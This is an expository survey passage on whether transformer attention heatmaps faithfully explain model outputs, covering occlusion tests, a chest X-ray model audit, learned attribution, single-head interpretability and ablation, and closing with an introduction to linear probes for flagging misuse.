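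Two of the findings almost certainly apply to transformers. Brunner and colleagues' proof covers any attention head that sees enough tokens, and Pruthi and colleagues trained misleading attention into BERT. The variation between training runs also has a close parallel in transformers. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets, a task a person would solve by matching each closing bracket to the most recent open one. Models with the same architecture and training data learned visibly different attention patterns, many of which did not resemble that procedure. Lopardo and colleagues add that in this setting the attention in a single layer can be nearly random while accuracy stays high. They also describe a transformer that learned topics almost as well as possible with equal attention weights, because its other parts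 compensated.

These are small models on artificial or simple tasks. Replacing the attention weights of a few heads in a trained language model is a more realistic test. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) does this with short programs that imitate where each head attends. Models with these substitutes did better on downstream tasks than models with the same heads removed. The exact weights therefore aren't essential, provided the new ones follow a similar pattern. But removing a head also removes everything it copies, so a comparison with equal or shuffled weights would show more clearly how much the pattern contributes.

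*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, presents the 2019 experiments as a reason researchers moved from looking at attention to intervening on heads. It says the experiments established that several attention patterns can implement the same computation. This slightly overstates the result for the adversarial weights, because Jain and Wallace inserted them by hand and no model had computed them.

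Attention can also stay the same while the output changes. Elhage and colleagues' head, for example, attended to "keep" for both correct and mistaken completions. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) reports a similar case in a language model that did not always follow an instruction to avoid a certain word. Among the prompts that caused most of the failures, the model gave the forbidden word in the instruction 1.1 percent of its attention when it failed and 1.2 percent when it succeeded. The words "Do not" received 0.6 percent in both cases. A reader could not have predicted from a heatmap of these averages whether the model would follow the instruction, although averaging over heads and layers may have hidden a difference in a few of them.

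## Heatmaps tested by hiding inputs and by studying their readers

Experiments that replace attention weights test what happens inside a model. People looking at a heatmap usually just want to know which words or parts of an image the answer depended on. Researchers can test this by hiding parts of the input and checking whether the answer changes most when the parts the heatmap marks brightest are missing.

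### Occlusion, deletion and insertion

In an occlusion test, a researcher hides one part of the input at a time and records how far the probability of the original answer falls. The results form a causal map, which the researcher compares with the heatmap. Suppose a model is asked a question about an image with four regions and answers "yes" with probability 0.90.

| Region | Heatmap weight | Probability with the region hidden | Drop |
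|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.92 | −0.02 |

The heatmap ranks A first, but the answer depended mostly on B. Spearman's correlation between the two rankings is 0.4. Region D has a negative drop because the model's confidence rose when D was hidden, so D counted against the answer.

A deletion test hides the regions one after another, brightest first, without restoring any. If the heatmap is good, the probability falls early and the area under its curve is small. For example, if hiding A, B, C and D in turn lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.88, 0.55, 0.40 and 0.30, the area is 0.61. Hiding them in the causal map's order (B, C, A, D) might lower it to 0.60, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.30, for an area of 0.53. An insertion test starts with everything hidden and reveals the brightest regions first, so a larger area is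 better.

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) uses two other scores. The top-k drop is the fall in the answer's log-probability after hiding the k highest-scoring parts together. To compute the linear datamodeling score (LDS), the researcher hides many random combinations of parts, adds up the heatmap scores of the parts still visible in each case, and correlates these sums with the answer's actual probabilities. Hiding parts in combination matters because two sentences may state the same fact, in which case hiding either one alone changes nothing.

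The main objection to all these tests is that an X-ray with a gray square, or a text with a missing sentence, may be unlike anything in the training data, so the model's answer may change only because the input is strange. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) therefore averages its results over three ways of removing a token: cutting it out, setting the attention it receives to zero, and replacing it with a mask token. Averaging makes the result less dependent on any one method, but all three can produce unfamiliar inputs.

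Madsen and colleagues avoid the problem by training their model, Steerling-8B, on text with randomly masked tokens, so inputs with hidden words resemble its training data. Few other text generators are trained this way. For models trained without masking, comparing two heatmaps' scores under the same kind of removal is safer than interpreting either score alone.

### An audit of medical models

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, applied the occlusion test to vision-language models that answer yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. They tested the medical model MedGemma-4B, two versions of it fine-tuned to answer reworded questions consistently, the general model Qwen3-VL, and the radiology model LLaVA-RAD. They covered one patch of each X-ray at a time on a 16 × 16 grid (8 × 8 for Qwen3-VL) and recorded the change in the answer's margin. The table gives the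 correlation between these changes and the model's attention to each patch.

| Model | Images | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, original | 474 | −0.098 | −0.121 to −0.075 |
| MedGemma, layers 15–19 fine-tuned | 474 | −0.050 | −0.071 to −0.030 |
| MedGemma, all layers fine-tuned | 474 | −0.168 | −0.190 to −0.146 |
| Qwen3-VL | 637 | −0.117 | −0.130 to −0.104 |
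| LLaVA-RAD | 637 | +0.137 | +0.117 to +0.156 |

LLaVA-RAD's positive correlation means little, because its answers matched its text-only answers 99.1 percent of the time. Its attention was being correlated with changes close to zero. The other four correlations are reliably negative but weak. Even a correlation of −0.168 accounts for less than 3 percent of the variation in the rankings, so these heatmaps are better described as uninformative than reversed.

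Results from a second set of X-rays support this interpretation. On 300 questions from the VinDr-CXR dataset, the three MedGemma versions had correlations of +0.061, +0.061 and +0.053. The sign differed from that in the first dataset, but the values were again near zero.

More elaborate heatmaps did no better than raw attention. In the MedGemma models, rollout, gradient-weighted attention and integrated gradients (which adds up gradients while the image fades in from a blank) had correlations between −0.18 and −0.28. These correlations use the size of each change regardless of direction, and raw attention scored about the same on that measure.

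Since such different methods all fail, the causal map itself may be part of the problem. A gray square used to hide a patch stands out more against the black margin of an X-ray than against soft tissue, which could exaggerate the importance of the margins. However, Sadanandan and Behzadan tried other fills, and none produced a positive correlation. An enlarged heart also covers many patches, so hiding one leaves most of the evidence visible.

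Sadanandan and Behzadan also checked whether the heatmaps highlighted the right anatomy. On 643 images in which radiologists had outlined the abnormality, no heatmap from a vision-language model had more than 22 percent of its weight inside the outline. On PadChest, the dataset used for the occlusion table, the original MedGemma's attention coverage was 3.7 percent for radiologists' boxes and 4.2 to 5.2 percent for shifted or random boxes. Two ordinary X-ray classifiers with Grad-CAM heatmaps passed the localisation tests and beat shuffled maps on every measure. The researchers conclude that the tests work and that the vision-language models' heatmaps fail them.

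The contrast between the classifiers and the vision-language models is less clear than that conclusion suggests. One classifier's heatmap had only 20.9 percent of its weight inside the outlines, so 22 percent doesn't by itself indicate failure. On a measure of pixel precision, that heatmap beat shuffled maps by 0.074, while attention from one fine-tuned MedGemma beat them by 0.107. In the insertion and deletion tests, one classifier's heatmap improved on a random order by 0.024, and the vision-language models' differences from random were no larger. The paper reports no occlusion correlation for the classifiers, so it is unclear how high a good heatmap would score on the central test.

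A radiologist's outline shows where the disease is, but the model may have used other parts of the image. If a model relied on a label in the corner, a faithful heatmap would highlight the label and fail the localisation test. The occlusion correlations are therefore more relevant evidence of faithfulness.

A model can depend on the right region even when no heatmap is available. CheXagent, a specialist X-ray model, doesn't expose the attention weights needed for a heatmap. On VinDr-CXR, covering the radiologist's box reduced its answer margin by 0.57 more than covering a random region of the same size. On PadChest, the difference was 0.04, and the confidence interval included zero.

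Sadanandan and Behzadan argue that looking at a heatmap is not a reliable way to check what an answer was based on. They don't claim that every explanation of a vision-language model fails, and they leave open whether models built to point at image regions would do better. They acknowledge that their grid can miss abnormalities smaller than a patch, and that they used a coarser grid for Qwen3-VL to save memory.

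### Learning which heads to use

The audit's basic heatmap averaged all the heads in layers 10 to 20. Cohen-Wang and colleagues instead learn how much each head should count. Their score for a part s of the input is

score(s) = Σ θₕ aₕ(s), summed over all heads in all layers

where aₕ(s) is the attention that head h gives to s, averaged over the tokens of the answer, and θₕ is a learned coefficient. To find the coefficients, they take 2,000 examples and hide about half the tokens at random, 32 times for each example. They then adjust the coefficients until the predicted effects correlate as closely as possible with the measured ones. This takes about 64,000 forward passes, but afterwards a new answer requires only its attention weights. Even if a fused kernel has discarded the weights, recomputing them takes less than half as long as a forward pass.

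In one example, the small model Phi-3.5-mini is given a report of an American football game and generates the statement that a kicker's shortest field goal was 21 yards. Averaged attention is highest on an apparently arbitrary token. Both the learned scores and a map built from 256 separate ablations of the same text highlight tokens related to the statement.

Across several summarisation and question-answering datasets, the learned scores did about as well as methods that run many ablations for every new answer. This held even for Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention did poorly. Coefficients trained on a general dataset worked about as well as those trained on the task itself. On HotpotQA, whose questions come with several irrelevant passages, keeping only the highest-scoring passages improved the models' answers.

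Kang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, apply the same idea to vision-language models that write out their reasoning. They group image patches into regions such as objects and blocks of text, then predict how much each region matters to each reasoning step. Across four models, their scores averaged an LDS of 0.70 to 0.72, compared with 0.40 to 0.41 for averaged attention. Random scores reached about 0.30, though one would expect them to be near zero, so averaged attention was only slightly better than chance. Coefficients trained on one kind of task were less accurate on others, with an LDS of 0.53 to 0.65 instead of 0.70 to 0.74.

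Attention weights therefore contain information about causes, but extracting it required thousands of experiments that measured those causes directly. This is consistent with the audit, which tested averaged attention and standard formulas. The learned heatmap predicts what an occlusion test would find, so it can be wrong about any particular answer.

The tests also favour the learned methods somewhat, because both papers use the same intervention for training and for scoring. They hide part of the input by blocking attention to it. In a vision-language model, the image encoder has usually mixed information between patches before the language model attends to them, so blocking a region's tokens may leave some of its content available through other tokens.

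### Influence that passes through earlier words

In a long answer, much of the prompt's influence reaches the conclusion through sentences the model has already written. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, trace this indirect influence. They start with any method that scores how much each earlier token affected a new one, then set negative scores to zero and rescale the rest to sum to 1.

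Suppose a model writes two tokens after a two-token prompt. The first new token gets 0.8 of its influence from prompt token 1 and 0.2 from prompt token 2. The second new token gets 0.1 from prompt token 1, 0.3 from prompt token 2, and 0.6 from the first new token. Prompt token 2 therefore has more direct influence on the second new token than prompt token 1 does. Adding the indirect paths through the first new token reverses the order, giving prompt token 1 a total of 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.58 and prompt token 2 a total of 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.42. If A is the matrix of direct shares and I is the identity matrix, A(I − A)⁻¹ adds up all the paths. The calculation resembles rollout, but the paths run through generated tokens instead of layers.

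Walker and Ewetz added this step to five existing methods and compared the results with direct influence alone. In deletion tests with Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, the graph version did better in all 80 comparisons in the two main tables, by an average of 11 percent in one and 16 percent in the other. They also measured how many of the relevant sentences received a roughly equal share of the credit in mathematics problems with irrelevant sentences added. The graph version improved this score by 40 percent on average and by up to 134 percent, although it did slightly worse in 3 of 20 comparisons.

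These results support tracing influence through the answer, but they are weaker evidence about attention. Only one of the five methods used attention weights, and it multiplied them by integrated gradients. On questions requiring several steps of reasoning, the graph reduced this method's deletion area from 0.470 to 0.418 with Llama 3 8B, where lower is better. A method that hides sentences and measures the effect improved from 0.341 to 0.307, so it scored better without the graph than the attention method did with it. However, the deletion test favors this method because both hide sentences in much the same way.

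### Evidence for or against the answer

Attention weights are never negative, so they can't show whether a token supported the answer or counted against it, as with "questionable" in Lopardo and colleagues' example. Liu and colleagues measure how often this problem arises by removing the token with the largest score. If the heatmap gave that token a positive score but the model's confidence rises without it, the explanation has the wrong polarity. The table shows how often this happened for business reviews (Yelp), news articles (AG News) and questions about images (VQA 2.0).

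| Score | Yelp | AG News | VQA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Attention × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |
| Attention × sign of the gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Attention × size of the gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |

Liu and colleagues emphasise the gradient's sign, which gives the direction of a token's effect. However, multiplying attention by the gradient's size, which does not indicate direction, helped just as much. This is probably because a token with almost no effect raises or lowers confidence largely by chance, so a method that picks more influential tokens will pass the test more often. Some of raw attention's failures therefore probably come from highlighting tokens that have little effect.

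Multiplying by the gradient is less reliable in deeper models. Its error rate was 14 percentage points higher in transformers than in the simpler attention models. Weighting attention by vector length doesn't solve the problem, because lengths, like attention weights, are never negative. Walker and Ewetz's graph leaves out negative influence to keep the calculation stable, so a sentence that counted against the answer may appear to have had no influence.

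Even a heatmap with the correct sign would not show what information the model took from the highlighted region. In *SPD-Faith Bench*, Lv, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked models to describe the differences between nearly identical images. Sometimes the attention map highlighted the changed region, but the model described the change incorrectly.

### Whether heatmaps help their readers

Heatmaps are meant for people to read, so researchers have also studied whether heatmaps increase readers' trust in a model or improve their decisions. As Jacovi and Goldberg argued, neither outcome shows that an explanation is faithful. The two outcomes can conflict, because someone who trusts a model more may accept more of its mistakes.

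Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, measured whether people learned when to trust a model. They divided 180 people from a university's psychology subject pool into nine groups. Everyone saw images of birds with a classifier's predictions, and eight groups also saw one type of explanation. Participants then judged which images the model would classify correctly. Justified positive trust is the share of the model's correct answers that a participant expected to be correct, and justified negative trust is the share of its errors that they expected to be errors. Reliance is proportional to the sum of the two.

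The five groups that saw heatmaps did not differ significantly from the group with no explanation. Explanations based on concepts such as stripes, or on what would have to change to get a different answer, did significantly better than heatmaps. On a scale from 0 to 9, participants rated the usefulness of Grad-CAM heatmaps at 1.7 and the concept-based explanations at 7.4.

The paper's heatmaps came from Grad-CAM and four other methods applied to a convolutional network, so none showed transformer attention weights, despite the paper's title. The experiment had about 20 people per group, so it could also have missed a modest benefit from the heatmaps. Its evidence that other explanations can be more helpful is stronger than its evidence that heatmaps have no effect.

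Many of the newer studies involve clinicians. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies with 861 clinicians in total. Twenty used Grad-CAM and only two used attention maps, so there is little evidence about attention itself. The table counts only studies that measured the outcome explicitly.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive effect | Mixed, no or negative effect |
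|---|---|---|---|
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 9 |
| Decisions or diagnostic accuracy | 34 | 23 | 11 |
| Safety, such as resisting wrong predictions | 6 | 2 | 4 |

This evidence is of low quality. The median study had 10 clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight studies at low risk of bias. An earlier review, *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust* (2024), found a significant positive association between explanations and trust in four of seven medical imaging studies.

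The count for decisions also overstates how much explanations help, because some studies compare a clinician working alone with one who receives both a prediction and an explanation. Ud Din and colleagues list a study of 35 neurosurgeons among the positive results. The surgeons diagnosed 25 brain scans with 82.5 percent accuracy on their own, 87.7 percent with the AI's prediction, and 88.5 percent with the prediction and a heatmap. Nearly all the improvement came from the prediction, and the gain from the heatmap was not statistically significant.

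*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026) reports a much more favourable result. Three radiologists assessed 912 images, always first without Grad-CAM heatmaps and then with them. With the heatmaps, their accuracy rose from 96.7 to 99.9 percent, and they read the images about 25 percent faster. But familiarity with the images by the second reading could explain some of the improvement in both accuracy and speed.

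Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, controlled the order better. They had 51 high-school students look for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays, once with AI assistance and once without, 28 days apart. About half the students started with the AI, which showed its prediction, a confidence score and a Grad-CAM heatmap. Judged against the public dataset's labels, accuracy rose from 60.4 to 65.3 percent with AI assistance. Judged against new diagnoses from a panel of radiologists, it rose from 78.4 to 80.8 percent, and the improvement was no longer statistically significant.

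The choice of labels mattered because the AI had learned from the public dataset, so if that dataset's labels were used for scoring, a student who copied the AI's mistake could be marked correct. The radiologists also judged 23 of the images too ambiguous to classify, which left fewer images and made any real effect harder to detect. Because the students always saw the heatmap and the prediction together, the study can't show what the heatmap added.

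Results from clinical use are less encouraging. In the only real-time deployment that Ud Din and colleagues found, emergency physicians received AI predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps but did not change their diagnoses. In another study, 28 clinicians assessed breast cancer cases with increasingly detailed explanations, including saliency maps. The additional detail made the system harder to understand, left trust unchanged and reduced diagnostic accuracy. The two studies that found a positive effect on safety used explanations designed to make clinicians question the AI, for example by presenting arguments for competing diagnoses.

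## What close study of single attention heads shows

Cohen-Wang and colleagues learned a coefficient for how much each attention head should count in a heatmap, but that coefficient doesn't show what the head does. To find out, researchers compare one head's attention across many texts, work out which features drive it, and change those features to see whether the output changes.

### Induction heads

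The best-understood heads are induction heads, which help a model continue a sequence that has already occurred. Suppose "Aunt Sally" appears in a text and "Aunt" appears again later. At the second "Aunt", an induction head attends to "Sally", the token that followed "Aunt" the first time. It copies information from that token, which raises the logit of "Sally" as the next token.

This usually takes two heads in different layers. A previous-token head attends from "Sally" to the "Aunt" just before it and stores, at the position of "Sally", the information that the preceding token was "Aunt". The induction head, in a later layer, forms its key for "Sally" partly from this information, so the key matches the query from the second "Aunt". Researchers call this K-composition because one head's output becomes part of another head's key.

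*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents an Anthropic tool for studying an attention head across a large body of text. The tool finds induction heads with an induction score. Wherever a token A is followed by B and later occurs again, it records the head's attention weight from the second A to B, then averages these weights. If the weights in three such places are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8, the score is 0.8.

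The induction score counts only exact repeats. In the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku, induction heads in early layers often copied literally, but those in the middle layers matched more loosely. Some linked words across languages, and others linked opposites or family terms such as "aunt" and "uncle". These looser heads can have low induction scores even though they work in much the same way as the literal ones.

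### Splitting an attention score into features

A heatmap can show that a head attended to "Sally" but not why. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, answer this with QK attribution, which splits a single attention score into interactions between pairs of features. A sparse autoencoder first writes the residual vectors at the attending position q and the attended position k as sums of features:

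x_q = Σ fᵢ uᵢ + r_q and x_k = Σ gⱼ uⱼ + r_k

Here fᵢ and gⱼ are feature strengths, uᵢ and uⱼ are feature directions, and each r contains the autoencoder's constant and whatever it failed to reconstruct. With W_QK as the product of the query matrix and the transposed key matrix, the attention score before softmax is

x_q W_QK x_kᵀ / √d = Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢ gⱼ (uᵢ W_QK uⱼᵀ) / √d + terms containing r_q or r_k

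The quantity uᵢ W_QK uⱼᵀ / √d measures how well query feature i matches key feature j in this head. The terms add up exactly to the score if we hold the layer normalisation scale at its recorded value. In models that encode position by rotating queries and keys, W_QK also depends on the distance between the tokens.

The numbers below are invented to show the calculation for the attention from the second "Aunt" to "Sally".

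| Query side (strength) | Key side (strength) | Match | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Aunt" (2) | Name of an aunt or uncle (3) | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| "Aunt" (2) | First name (1) | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Constant (1) | Name of an aunt or uncle (3) | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Constant (1) | First name (1) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Total | | | 4.0 |

If ten other tokens each have a score of 0, "Sally" gets an attention weight of 0.85. Removing the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature lowers its score to 0.7 and its weight to 0.17. But if one of the other tokens also had a score of 4, the weight of "Sally" would be 0.46, and the table would be the same. QK attribution therefore explains the score, but the weight also depends on the other tokens' scores. Kamath and colleagues could inspect those scores too, but they had no automatic way to find which ones mattered.

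OV attribution does the same for what a head copies. The contribution of a feature j at the attended token to a feature m in the next layer at the attending token is

α gⱼ hₘ (uⱼ W_OV · uₘ)

where α is the attention weight and hₘ is the strength of feature m. If "Sally" has a strength of 3, "say Sally" has a strength of 2 and the match through the head is 0.5, a weight of 0.85 gives a contribution of 2.55.

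Kamath and colleagues tested the explanation on Claude 3.5 Haiku with the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The attributions indicated that the relevant heads attended to names, especially those of aunts and uncles. The researchers then removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from the keys at "Sally" without changing what the heads would copy from there. The model then predicted generic names for aunts instead of "Sally". Since the intervention changed only where the heads attended, the experiment links the feature to the answer through the heads' attention.

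In a second experiment, Kamath and colleagues asked whether a banana is yellow. One group of heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the colour matched the object, and another group did so when it didn't. The researchers weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in the queries of these heads. Attention to "banana" fell in the first group and rose in the second, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". A heatmap averaged over both groups could show a link between the colour and "banana" in either case, so the reader would need to know which heads produced the link.

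These explanations depend on the quality of the autoencoder's features. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, start instead from a property the researcher chooses. They pair many queries with keys that share the property and with keys that don't, then compare how the query and key entries vary together in each case. The difference identifies the directions through which the property affects attention. In a small head trained on artificial data with two such properties, swapping the key components for both properties between two tokens moved all the attention from one token to the other. Swapping random directions had much less effect. The method works less well when a head packs several properties into too few dimensions, and it can find only properties that researchers think to look for.

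### Four heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Luger and colleagues used HeadVis to study four heads on ordinary text. They explained the first from end to end. In a poem, it attended from the second token of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The largest QK interaction was between a query feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line and a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV circuit then copied the line break, making another line break more likely. A heatmap would highlight the first line break but would not show that the link depended on rhyme.

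The second head, in an early layer, did three unrelated jobs. Earlier research had found that it helped measure the width of a line by attending from one line break to the previous one. It also joined parts of long words, attending from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability", and parts of years, attending from "776" to "1" in "1776". The head's queries, keys and outputs formed a separate cluster for each job. When the researchers tried different years in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a limit that neither the heatmaps nor the feature attributions had revealed.

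The third head had seemed to select answers to multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts on which it was most active contained such a question. It also helped classify sentiment and continue dialogues. In each case it copied content that the model had marked as relevant, but the features involved differed. The head's key matrix mapped several of these features close together, although they were nearly perpendicular in the residual stream. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has one general function. They have no description of that function precise enough to test on every text, so a few well-chosen examples could be misleading.

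The fourth head often attended between place names. The researchers generated 185 sentences, each stating that five cities were in one country, although one was not. In 98 percent of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the other cities. Choosing at random would pick the foreign city 20 percent of the time.

The head's query and key matrices explain the preference. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities had an average cosine similarity of 0.17. After the head converted them into queries and keys, the similarity was −0.47, while the similarity for foreign cities was close to zero. The head therefore gave a country's own cities lower scores. This explanation is convincing for sentences of this form, but the head was also active on many ordinary texts that did not fit the pattern, so the researchers think it describes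 only part of what the head does.

### When the highlighted word is not the source

In one of those texts, the fourth head's attention seemed to make no sense. From "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast", it gave a weight of 0.87 to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. The text was about a trip to Zambia and had earlier mentioned Chikumbuso, a Zambian charity. A head in an earlier layer had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso" and written Zambian features at the position of "a". The fourth head's keys responded to those features, which is again K-composition. The fourth head was therefore attending from the country that didn't belong, Ivory Coast, to a position that held information about Zambia.

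When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight on "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With "Lusaka", Zambia's capital, it fell to 0.10. Both results fit the explanation, but the median for the other 51 African countries was 0.27, so most of the fall also occurred with a typical country from that group. The difference between 0.08 and 0.27 is better evidence for a Zambia-specific effect. Removing the Zambian features from "a" and measuring the weight again would be a more direct test.

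When a model recalls facts, the position a head attends to also may not show what information the head copies. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) describes causal tracing, in which researchers corrupt the subject of a statement and then restore one activation at a time from a normal run. Across 1,000 facts, the corruption lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At this token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. A head that attends from there to the end of a name may therefore copy a fact that an MLP supplied and that isn't in the text.

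Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, identify such messages more generally, as low-dimensional signals that some components write at a token and later heads read. A highlighted word therefore marks where a head read from. To find the source of the information, a researcher has to trace what earlier layers wrote at that token.

### Removing or replacing a head

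Even a head with a clear attention pattern may do little for a particular task. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) examines a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. Two heads in its first layer concentrated their attention equally, each with a normalised entropy of 0.22. Removing one had a large effect on the predictions, while removing the other had almost none.

The same caution applies to individual positions. Chen and colleagues, whose UNPACK method produced the backward split of a logit, compared two ways of dividing a head's credit among the tokens it attends to. One uses attention weights alone, and the other also uses how far each copied vector points in the direction of the attention block's output. On sentences like the one about Alice and Bob, the first token ranked as the most important input in 32 percent of cases with weights alone, and in none when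 the copied vectors were included. The comparison involved no intervention.

Chen and colleagues did test another part of UNPACK by intervention. They scored each component by how strongly its output affected the attention scores of later heads, then removed that output from what the later attention blocks read. They made the same comparison for MLPs. Across five models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, removing higher-scoring components did more damage, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.96 within layers. This is good evidence that tracing what feeds a head's keys identifies important components. But the scores and the damage are totals over many sentences, so they don't identify the cause of any single answer.

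Ablation can mislead if it is implemented incorrectly. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found a mistake in existing code that was meant to switch off one head in GPT-2. The code set part of the attention block's output to zero after the output matrix had already mixed all the heads. The correct method sets the head's values to zero before the mixing. On a task where the model had to repeat a four-word sequence, the two methods' results had a correlation of only 0.06, and none of the five most important heads under one method were in the top five under the other.

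GPT-2 already completed 99.5 percent of these sequences correctly, so removing a head could make it less confident without changing its accuracy much. Huang therefore measured the log-probability of the right word. Removing one of the top five heads lowered it by an average of 0.41 (a drop of about a third in probability), compared with 0.03 for random heads. Huang chose the heads on one half of the examples and measured their effect on the other half, so selection alone does not explain the result. But the evidence that these heads mattered more for copying than for arithmetic was weak, and weaker still in a larger test.

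None of the five heads is an obvious induction head. Four are in the first two layers and one is in the last, while the two induction heads that Chen and colleagues name in this model are in layers 5 and 6. Early heads may rank highly because almost everything later in the model depends on them, and a single induction head may rank low because other heads can do the same job. The heads whose ablation does the most damage are therefore not necessarily the ones that perform the task.

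Setting a head's output to zero can also create a state that never occurred in training. Mean ablation, which *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* describes, reduces this problem by replacing the head's output with its average. Patching replaces it with the head's output from a run on another input. In *Representations in Motion* (2026), patching most heads individually had little or no effect on a model's answer, but patching any of a few heads in the middle layers had a large effect. Patching the highest-ranked heads together recovered most of the change in behaviour, while patching the same number of randomly chosen heads did almost nothing.

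*Head pursuit* ranks heads by how relevant their outputs are to a concept. Editing as few as 1 percent of the heads, chosen this way, could suppress or strengthen the concept in a model's output. Both results support the view that a few heads can matter a great deal, provided researchers don't choose them by how their heatmaps look.

### Backup heads

Other heads can hide a head's importance. The best-known case is GPT-2's choice between two names in sentences like the one about Alice and Bob, where three "name mover" heads help copy the correct name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the correct name's logit is normally 2.57 higher than the other name's. Removing all three heads changes this gap by only 0.28, or 11 percent, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the three heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage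 as the sum of their individual effects.

A backup that does nothing until another head fails looks exactly like an irrelevant head in the intact model. Gong and colleagues therefore measure every head's effect twice:

growth = effect of removing the head after the main heads are gone − effect of removing it from the intact model

If removing a head has an effect of 0.01 in the intact model and 0.30 once the name movers are gone, its growth is 0.29. A head with an effect of 0.30 in both cases has a growth of zero. This measure identified the known backups with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.60 for ordinary ablation of single heads. When the researchers instead removed other groups of three heads that did similar damage, the AUROC fell to 0.40. The backups therefore respond to the loss of the name movers specifically, rather than to damage in general. The method requires knowing the main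 heads in advance.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that backups switch on. They argue that compensating components already push against the main signal in the intact model, and that removing the signal only releases this push. They describe a component's contribution to the correct answer as

E(λ) = c + γλ

where λ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the main signal no longer distinguishes the two answers, and −1 when it favours the wrong one. Suppose c is 0.5 and γ is −2. The component contributes −1.5 in the intact model and 0.5 at λ = 0. It now supports the correct answer, but it has followed the same rule throughout.

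Ahmad and colleagues tested this on true-or-false questions in four language models. They examined 81 components, mostly chosen because their weights promoted or suppressed words for truth or falsehood. Of these, 68 responded reliably to changes in the main signal, and 52 of the 68 opposed it. Lines fitted to three values of λ also predicted the contributions fairly well at two values in between. In GPT-2's name task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the rule, and all seven opposed the main signal.

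That leaves three heads unexplained. The share of opposing components may be high because of how the researchers chose the components. Gong and colleagues' AUROC of 0.60 also suggests that the backups' effects in the intact model don't differ much from those of other heads. The two explanations may therefore fit different heads.

A single head may also be too small a unit to study. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a replacement for an attention layer, built from learned features. When they limited each feature to one head, the replacement needed two to four times as many active features to be equally accurate. They call this preliminary evidence that models spread some attention behaviours over several heads. As of May 2026, Luger and colleagues knew of no confirmed example of this in a large language model.

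## Probes that score activations in live systems

Working out what one attention head does takes many experiments, which is far too slow for checking live conversations. Companies that want to catch misuse in them use probes instead. A probe learns from labelled examples which activations tend to accompany, say, a request for help with a cyberattack. It takes little computation to run because the model has already computed the activations. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that linear probes, which added almost no computation, did about as well as a separate classifier 2 percent of the model's size.

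### From labelled examples to an alert

A linear probe gives an activation vector h the score

s = w · h + b

where w is a learned vector with one weight per entry of h, and b is a learned constant. The sigmoid function turns the score into a value between 0 and 1, p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). To train the probe, a developer runs the model on texts labelled harmful (y = 1) or harmless (y = 0) and records the activations at one layer. Training then adjusts w and b to minimise the average of

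−y ln p − (1 − y) ln(1 − p)

and leaves the model itself unchanged.

Suppose h has two entries, w is (1, −0.5) and b is −1. The activation (4, 1) then scores 2.5, and p is 0.92. The loss is 0.08 if the text is harmful and 2.58 if it is harmless. In the harmless case, a training step subtracts a small multiple of the activation from w. With a learning rate of 0.1, w becomes (0.63, −0.59) and b becomes −1.09. The same activation now scores 0.84, and p falls to 0.70.

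The developer also chooses a threshold above which the system raises an alert, using validation data excluded from the probe's training. For example, to flag at most 5 of 100 harmless conversations, the developer can set the threshold between their fifth- and sixth-highest scores. The final test needs a third set of data, because a threshold usually works best on the data used to choose it.
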